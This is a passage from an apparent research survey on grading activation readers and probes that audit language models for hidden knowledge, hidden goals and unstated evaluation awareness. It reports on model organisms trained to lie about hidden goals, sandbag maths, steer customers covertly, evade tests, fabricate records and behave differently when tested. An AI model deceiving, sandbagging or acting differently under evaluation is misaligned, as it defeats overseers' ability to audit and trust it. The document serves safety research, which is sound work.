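The method also needs a list of candidate answers. After Dingeto used an unlearning procedure to remove a subject from one model, recognition fell from 85 to 39 percent, close to the 35 percent for questions whose answers it had never known. A low result therefore doesn't show whether the knowledge was erased or was never there. The model could also be concealing what it knows, because Dingeto was able to train a model to evade the test.

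Oracles can sometimes detect false denials too. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. One, for example, invents citations when it answers questions about AI safety. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about the other models' goals, so some of its denials were lies and others were honest. An oracle then read the activations and judged whether the model had answered truthfully.

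The oracle's scores separated lies from honest denials with an AUC of 0.80 to 1.00. Text inversion can't easily explain this, because the same denial is a lie from one model and honest from another. A reader that judged only by the goal in question would do well on some models and badly on others. On five of the eight models, however, most lies scored below 0.5, meaning the oracle favored the answer that the model had been truthful. An auditor who read only the oracle's verdicts would have missed most of those lies, even though they generally scored higher than honest denials.

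The oracle did worst on a model trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English. With the threshold set to flag 2 percent of honest denials, it caught 18 of 282 lies, or 6 percent, compared with 13 to 99 percent on the other seven models. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when the conversation contains only the question. When they added an example of the behavior earlier in the conversation, the AUC of their own probe rose from 0.63 to 0.93. The increase fits their suggestion, but the example also put evidence of the lie into the text, and the probe may have responded to that evidence.

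Another of the eight gives clearer evidence that context matters. It was trained to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to behave like the original model with free-tier customers. At the same 2 percent false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94 percent of its denials to enterprise customers and 2 percent of its denials to free-tier customers, though the weights were identical. The tester therefore has to check the model's behavior in the same context as the tap. If a reader misses the hidden goal in a conversation with a free-tier customer, the tester can't call this a reader gap just because the model admitted or displayed the goal elsewhere.

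### When the probe or the reader supplies the knowledge

Several of these findings rest on probes, which can succeed because of what they learn in their own training, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that even an extraction method that requires no training can introduce its own assumptions.

When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions instead of judging them, they found that surface features could explain a probe's success. A probe on the 4-billion-parameter model's activations predicted which conclusions were correct with an AUC of 0.818, but a classifier that saw only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, reached 0.947. The models often failed by writing fragments, so bad answers were easy to spot from the text. An activation reader that output "the model knows its answer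 is wrong" would have seemed to detect hidden knowledge for the same reason.

Gekhman and colleagues were also concerned that, in studies that judge one answer at a time, an activation may show that the model is unsure of its answer without containing a better one. Ranking all the candidate answers to a question is a harder test, because uncertainty about the question doesn't favor any one of them.

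A carefully controlled probe doesn't always find something, which is somewhat reassuring. In another experiment, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked Qwen3-0.6B whether the ant ended up at a given position. The wrong positions were the true endpoints of other paths, so the position alone didn't reveal the answer. The model again said "yes" every time. On paths of four to six steps, the probe reached only 0.581 and the output margin 0.538. On shorter paths, which the model could partly follow, the probe reached 0.704. If probes supplied the knowledge themselves, the probe should have done better on the long paths.

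Readers are riskier than linear probes because they already have a language model's general knowledge. The reader that Li and colleagues trained on information about invented people described those people just as readily from the activations of a target that had no information about them. Readers also make plain mistakes, as the autoencoders in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* did. A reader's extra claims may reflect the target's hidden knowledge, but a tester shouldn't assume so when the reader often hallucinates.

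### Scoring claims the model's answers don't support

*LUMOS* (2026) criticizes behavioral tests and probes because researchers rarely check the conclusions against what the model saw in training. That is a good reason to calculate precision and the rate of false claims only from facts the model cannot have, such as the author of a novel that the tester invented.

The natural facts that the model gets wrong are already in the undetermined class, but harder questioning may move some of them out of it. The results above suggest several ways to try:

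1. Change the format, and look at the model's scores for each candidate answer as well as the answer it prints.
2. Propose answers, both right and wrong, and ask whether each is correct. In *Inside-Out*, the probability that the model gave to "True" was the best of the output-based scores for every model and relation.
3. Put a few worked examples about other facts in the prompt.
4. Let the model reason before it answers, although this shows what the model can reach, not what the reader received.
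5. Remove any pressure to answer falsely. To establish what a model believed before they pressed it to change its answer, Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions to which it gave the same answer in all ten neutral attempts.

Each additional method gives the model another chance to be right by luck, so the tester should apply the same methods to the invented facts and count how many the model "recovers". The tester must also apply them to every natural fact the model got wrong, including those on which the reader reported nothing. Checking only the facts the reader made claims about could change the grade of a claim from false to true, but could never reveal knowledge the reader missed.

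Suppose we add 200 such natural facts to the earlier example, in which the reader made specific claims about 20 percent of the invented facts. When questioned harder, the model gives the right answer for 40 of the 200.

| Facts | Number | Reader's specific claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, so the model cannot have them | 500 | 100 | False |
| Natural, recovered by harder questioning | 40 | 15, all matching the recovered answer | True |
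| Natural, never recovered | 160 | 35 | Undetermined |

The reader's precision on the natural facts would be 15/50, or 30 percent, if all 35 undetermined claims were false, and 100 percent if they were all true. Neither figure is worth publishing by itself. The tester can instead report recall on the recovered facts, which is 15/40, or about 38 percent, and compare how often the reader makes claims about the remaining 160 facts with how often it does so about invented ones. These rates are 22 and 20 percent, so the undetermined claims look much like the reader's ordinary false claims.

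If the rate on the unrecovered facts were 50 percent, the model might have many facts that no question could draw out, or the reader might produce more claims about real novels because its training data included text about them. Running the reader on activations from an unrelated prompt would help distinguish these explanations. The tester shouldn't credit the target with any claim that the reader still makes from those activations, even if the claim is true.

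## Grading claims about what the model will do and why

An auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users, or behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, needs true statements about what the model will do and why. A reader that can name the author of *Middlemarch* is little help with this. A tester can grade statements about what the model will do and why against its behavior too, but can't get the correct answers just by asking it a few factual questions.

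| Reader's claim | Example | Behavior that checks it |
|---|---|---|
| What the model will output | "The model is about to answer B" | Let the model continue |
| What influenced its output | "The model chose B because the user prefers it" | Remove the influence and run the model again |
| What it believes about its situation | "The model thinks this is a test" | Compare its conduct in situations where the belief should differ |

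A tester can check an activation reader's prediction of what the model will do by letting the model continue and comparing the output with the prediction. Claims about why the model does something are harder to check. Removing a supposed influence from the prompt shows only what the model does on a different prompt, so the tester has to infer the influence from the difference in behavior. Claims about the model's beliefs are harder still, because a model that suspects a test but acts as usual looks the same as one that suspects nothing.

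### Labels that vary from run to run

Suppose a model given the same prompt answers A on 70 percent of runs and B on the rest. An oracle reads the activations at the end of the prompt and predicts A, but the model answers B. The oracle hasn't made a mistake. The model samples its answer after computing those activations, so they are the same on every run and can't show which answer it will give on a particular one. The best possible reader would report a 70 percent chance of A.

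If the model's most common answer came up 80 percent of the time on average across items, a reader that always named that answer would score only 80 percent when graded against single runs. Greedy decoding removes the sampling randomness, but it hides whether the top answer had a probability of 51 or 99 percent.

It is better to run the model many times and use the rate as the label. A claim about an influence needs two rates, p₁ with the influence and p₂ without it. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference is

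√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

The uncertainty is greatest when both rates are near 50 percent.

| Runs per condition | 95% margin on the difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±44 points |
| 30 | ±25 points |
| 100 | ±14 points |
| 200 | ±10 points |

Small samples can therefore establish only large effects. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study of how prompt edits change a model's behavior, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used 30 runs per condition. They counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the rate of a behavior by at least 50 points, and as having none if it moved the rate by at most 15. They discarded edits that fell in between.

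If the true rate is 50 percent and an edit has no effect, the chance that it appears to move the rate by 50 points is about 0.01 percent with 30 runs and 4 percent with 10. The "no effect" labels are less reliable, because an edit that actually lowers a rate from 65 to 35 percent will appear to move it by 15 points or less about one time in nine.

More runs don't help if the behavior depends on incidental wording. In one example from Karvonen and colleagues, small changes to a prompt switched the name of a story's protagonist from Sarah to Anna for no apparent reason. They therefore had an agent redo each edit from a written description, and about 90 percent of the results replicated.

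### Predicting the next output

Jakkli and colleagues tested whether the oracle could predict the target model's answer to an arithmetic problem before the model gave it, with the model's written reasoning switched off. The oracle's only answers were "10" and "12", whether it read the whole prompt or just the formatting tokens right before the answer. It answered "10" both when the true answer was 138 and when it was −8,369. The researchers didn't check how highly the oracle ranked the right number, so a fixed preference for "10" and "12" may have hidden some information about the answer.

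The activations also came from halfway through the network, where the model may not have finished the calculation. The label for such a test has to be the number the model goes on to write, even if it is wrong, because a reader that predicts the model's error is right about the model. Models make many arithmetic errors when they can't write out their reasoning.

In another test, Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle whether the model was about to answer A or B on the 20 prompts from the disputed sycophancy experiment. The model answered B when the prompt contained a hint about the user's preference and A otherwise. The oracle's AUC was 0.55, but 20 cases are too few to distinguish a useless oracle from a fairly good one. A high score would also have been ambiguous, because the oracle could have recovered the hint from the activations and deduced the answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are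 Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* nonetheless describes oracles as at or near chance on all three of its tasks where text inversion can't help, including the arithmetic test.

AObench, the collection of tests by Bauer and colleagues, includes a prediction test with a better-defined label. The tester interrupts the model partway through its written reasoning on a multiple-choice question and forces it to answer immediately. The oracle has to predict that answer from the activations. If the model would answer B when interrupted but C after finishing, B is the right label, because the activations can't reflect reasoning that hasn't happened yet.

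Bauer and colleagues report that their training changes raised the average AObench score from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, and that scores improved on most of the individual tests. A text-only control is essential on the interruption test because a reader can often guess the answer from the reasoning so far. The control is even more important on AObench's number test, where the oracle has to recover the numbers in an equation from that equation's activations and can do so by text inversion alone.

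### Mathematics without written reasoning

Autoencoders can't take a question, so a tester has to check whether their descriptions contain the model's next output. In *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, Hu and Greenblatt (2026) did this with about 900 competition problems that the target models had to answer immediately. They took the activation at the last position before the answer and had language models grade the autoencoder's description of it. The table gives results for the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 45 correctly.

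| The description… | Gemma, right answers | Gemma, wrong answers | Llama, right answers | Llama, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles it out from other numbers | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| gives reasoning that leads to it | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The model's wrong answers are more informative in this test than its right ones. A reader that recovers the problem from the activation and solves it independently will often match the model's right answers, but it is unlikely to reproduce the model's particular mistakes. An oracle for Qwen3-8B seemed to solve problems this way. Given access to the activations over the problem text, it wrote convincing solutions about as often when the model's own answer was badly wrong as when it wasn't.

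The low scores don't prove that the autoencoders missed anything, though. Hu and Greenblatt trained probes on limited data to predict the first token of Gemma's answer. The probes were about 80 percent accurate at the last layer, but at the autoencoder's layer they did no better than always guessing "1". Gemma may not have computed its answer by that layer.

The autoencoder appeared to explain one of Gemma's wrong answers. The problem asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite. The answer is 6, but Gemma wrote 561. The autoencoder's description mentioned Carmichael numbers, which are composite numbers that pass a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of them. When Hu and Greenblatt edited the mistake out of the description and steered Gemma with the difference, it answered 6.

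Šekrst and Geld recommend this kind of intervention. Across 65 candidate problems, steering with a problem's own edited description corrected 11 answers. That would have been persuasive without the control, in which steering with the edited description from a random other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation in almost any direction was apparently enough to correct some wrong answers. A tester who uses steering to confirm an explanation should run this comparison.

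Bazzani and Mossing use a more lenient mathematics test. Qwen3-8B answered 4,913 problems without writing out its reasoning, and their autoencoder wrote five descriptions of the activation just before each answer. A judge saw the problem and the model's answer, and the autoencoder passed if any of the five descriptions contained a plausible method. The test does not establish which method the model used, so a pass shows only that the autoencoder described a plausible one.

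The model's behavior could supply the missing label. In one example from Hu and Greenblatt, the autoencoder's description gave the formula for the number of diagonals in a polygon, n(n − 3)/2, before Gemma correctly answered that an octagon has 20. They point out that Gemma may have memorized that answer and recalled the formula without using it. A tester could ask about a polygon with 23 sides, whose 230 diagonals Gemma is less likely to have memorized. A right answer would support the description, but a wrong one might be an arithmetic error.

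### The hint test

A claim about influence requires a second run of the model. The test by Bazzani and Mossing that used black squares as hints works as follows:

1. Show Qwen3-8B the 30 correctly marked questions, then a 31st with a wrong option marked.
2. Sample five answers to the last question at a temperature of 0.7.
3. Remove the square from the last question and sample five more.
4. Label the item "influenced" if the model picks the marked option with the square and the right option without it. Label it "not influenced" if the model gives the same wrong answer both times. Drop the item unless at least four of the five answers agree in each condition.
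5. Balance the two groups for difficulty, which leaves 438 items in each.
6. Give the autoencoder the activation at the last square. A judge reads its description, along with 48 others labelled "influenced" or "not influenced", and estimates the probability that the square influenced the answer.

The score is the AUC of those probabilities. The label is hard to infer from the text, because every item contains the same pattern of squares and ends in a wrong answer. Balancing for difficulty matters because the model knows the answer to every influenced question. Without it, a reader could score well by detecting only whether a question was easy.

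The 48 labelled examples make the test more sensitive but also change what it measures. The judge can pick up any difference in wording between the two groups, so a good score is possible even if no description states that the square influenced the model.

The tap's position may help explain why neither a better recipe nor training beyond 100 iterations raised the scores on this test. Unless the marked option comes last, the model hasn't processed all the options when it reaches the square, so it may not have computed whether to follow the hint. Moving the tap to the end of the question would test this. Bazzani and Mossing suggest instead that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done on another prompt, citing the prompt-edit study by Karvonen and colleagues.

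### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

Hint tests use one kind of influence that the experimenter chose in advance. Karvonen and colleagues wanted more varied influences, so they looked for odd behavior in responses to prompts taken mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read 30 responses to each prompt, flagged anything unexpected, and wrote a yes/no question to measure it. An agent then edited the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times, and reran the model after each edit.

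In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. The code named the function's parameters "max" and "min", although the function could return values above "max". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused the error.

To test the readers, Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the rate of the behavior by at least 30 points. In some conditions, Opus could also consult an activation reader up to five times. They repeated the experiment with two other models as predictors. The table gives the AUC on 1,294 edits, with Gemma as the target.

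| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Conversation and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Conversation and language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Conversation and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No reader improved any predictor, and two readers made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was similar with Qwen3-8B as the target. Changing the number of consultations or token positions made no real difference for Opus, with effects on the AUC between −0.012 and +0.004.

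The readers' output did change the predictions. With the language autoencoder, Opus predicted more often that an edit wouldn't matter. Its accuracy fell from 73 to 63 percent on the edits that did matter and rose from 74 to 81 percent on those that didn't.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. A judge found an explicit statement of the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed the behavior. Looser clues appeared for 47 percent of the edits that changed the behavior and 30 percent of those that didn't, but adding these clues to Opus's predictions from the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001.

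A description can also be accurate and still suggest the wrong cause. In one task, a user asked about goals set by streamers on Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions at that name listed famous streamers. xqc is one, so Gemma may well have represented that fact. But Opus wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the name because the streamer was famous and that changing the default would have no effect. The study measures whether readers help with prediction, so a reader that fails may still be making true claims.

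A model's own written explanations have done better on a similar test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to answer questions on health, business and ethics and explain their answers. Another model then predicted how each would answer a closely related question. Across 7,000 such questions, the explanations consistently contained useful information, though some were misleading. The questions differed from those used to test activation readers, so the comparison is loose, but the result suggests that an explanation can improve this kind of prediction.

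Readers have also been more useful on models with planted quirks. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that narrow fine-tuning makes a quirk stand out, for example as a secret word that appears nowhere in the prompt. But the causes they studied were ordinary parts of the prompt, such as parameter names. If a reader's output mentions one of these, the auditor learns only what the prompt contains, unless the output also describes what the model did with it.

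### Need activations contain counterfactual facts?

When the model reads a question with a square, it computes an answer to that question. It doesn't have to compute how it would have answered without the square, so the activations may not contain that information for a reader to report.

Suppose the model's score for an option is the larger of two numbers, 2 from its own knowledge and 8 from the square. An activation that contains both numbers is enough to work out that the score would have been 2 without the square. A later activation might contain only the 8, which is all the model needs to answer. In that case, nobody can tell from the activations from that point on whether the square changed the score.

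Real activations may contain some of the information needed to predict the other run. If an activation represents both the right option and the marked one, the model had probably computed the right answer, and the square may have overridden it. But the prediction also requires knowing how the model combines the two, which depends on its weights. Karvonen and colleagues accept that causal claims may require access to the weights, but say it is also possible that the activations contain the information and current tools fail to extract it.

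Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behavior, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen. Then they swapped the roles. Each model can draw on its own activations when it predicts its own behavior, but neither predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data. This fits the idea that activations add little. However, earlier researchers found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models in a hint test, and Karvonen and colleagues think their more varied task might need more training data before an advantage appears.

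Some evidence suggests that activations carry information about paths the model didn't take. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) used activations to predict how uncertain a model was at different points in its written reasoning. They also found that the model was easier to steer at points where it was more uncertain. But knowing that a model could have answered differently doesn't establish that removing one black square would have changed its answer.

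A reader's failure on the hint test therefore counts as a reader gap only once someone shows that the activation contained the label. To check this, the tester could train a probe on some of the 876 labelled items and test it on the rest. If the probe separated influenced from uninfluenced answers and the autoencoder's descriptions didn't, the reader would have missed information that was in the activation.

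The "not influenced" label is also narrower than it sounds. Karvonen and colleagues built their own hint tests from cases such as a user who volunteers an opinion before asking whether someone behaved badly. They labeled a case negative when the model would have given the same answer without the opinion. The model may still have relied on the opinion, as a person with two sufficient reasons for a decision can act on either. A reader that reports "the model is going along with the user" would then lose marks for a claim that might be true. The second run does refute the stronger claim that the model would have answered differently without the opinion.

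### When the model has invented something

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an autoencoder could reveal that a model internally represents its own output as made up. They wrote 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up a license record, that were impossible because a required tool was broken. They kept the tasks where Qwen3-8B reliably fabricated the missing record without disclosing it. The autoencoder then wrote 48 descriptions of activations from the fabricated passage, and a judge decided whether each one indicated fabrication, as a phrase such as "mock license records" would. On transcripts without fabrication, the judge found such an indication in about 1 percent of descriptions.

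The model's behavior shows that it invented the record, but not that it represented the record as invented while writing it. A reader could also detect from the activations that the tool was broken and infer that the record must be false. A useful control would keep the broken tool in the transcript but supply the record from another source, so that the model reports something true.

The scores varied so much between autoencoders trained the same way from different random seeds that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare training methods. If the seed alone gives scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two methods with three seeds each has a standard error of about 8 points, however many items the test has. More training runs would reduce that error, but they cost far more than test items. Anyone who grades only one released reader should be careful about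 extending the result to the method that produced it.

### Unstated suspicion of being tested

Auditors care a lot about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them. A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to this awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of evaluations and the older Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated unprompted in 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question may prompt a suspicion that the model didn't have before.

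Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoders to look for this kind of suspicion. They acknowledge that they can't check the results against ground truth because a model's beliefs can't be observed, so they varied how much the input resembled a test. The autoencoders' descriptions mentioned evaluation more often on test transcripts than on real user traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. They conclude that autoencoders can identify unstated evaluation awareness.

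That conclusion seems too strong. A reader that recovered the text and classified it by whether it looked like a test would produce the same pattern, whatever the target model believed. The experiment also compares groups of transcripts, so it can't show whether the reader was right about any single transcript.

In *A Model Organism*, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to show in its behavior when it believes it is being evaluated. They used about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models, the X100 series, that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. Further training taught the model to stop discussing evaluation in its written reasoning while still producing the symbol. The tester can use the symbol to label each answer, but it means nothing to a reader built from the original model.

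The label is useful only if the symbol depends on the model's belief, not on some feature of the questions. Donnelly and colleagues tested this by telling the model about its situation in the system prompt. The table shows how often the model produced the symbol on three of their datasets when the prompt identified it as an X100 model.

| Dataset | Told nothing more | Told it is an evaluation | Told it is not | Told it is deployed |
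|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 7.6% |

The questions stay the same across each row, so the symbol can't depend on them alone. But the model may just be reacting to the word "evaluation" in the system prompt. The final column also poses a problem, because telling the model it was deployed barely changed its behavior on exam questions. Donnelly and colleagues reply that someone can evaluate a deployed model, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

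The symbol also reflects only part of what the original model notices. It appeared more often on prompts where the original model had remarked that the input looked like a test question, but not on prompts where the model was suspicious of the intentions behind a request. The symbol stayed rare on agent tasks, even when the prompt announced an evaluation. A missing symbol is therefore weak evidence that the model suspected nothing, especially on harmful requests and agent tasks.

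Donnelly and colleagues then tested whether activation-reading methods could predict the symbol before the model produced it. Predictions were best at the position just before the written reasoning began. There, the best of 18 ways of scoring the oracle had a median AUC of 0.632 across four datasets, compared with 0.580 for the best score from the same model without its oracle training. The best linear probe reached 0.661, and the best version of a method that converts activations into likely words reached 0.717. These figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best results from many attempts.

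One of the four datasets also contained a shortcut, because the first word of each prompt, either "Answer" or "Make", was enough to predict the symbol with an AUC of 0.973. A reader could have scored almost perfectly on that dataset by text inversion, so a behavioral label still needs a text-only control.

The readers may not be the only cause of the modest scores. Donnelly and colleagues built every method on the original model, and fine-tuning may have changed how the target represents evaluation. The model may also form its suspicion during its reasoning, after the tap, although scores on most datasets were no better at later positions. To check the timing, a tester could use the interruption from AObench, stopping the model at the tap and making it answer immediately, and then count how often the symbol appears. If the symbol appears only when the model has time to reason, a reader that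 found no suspicion at the tap was right.
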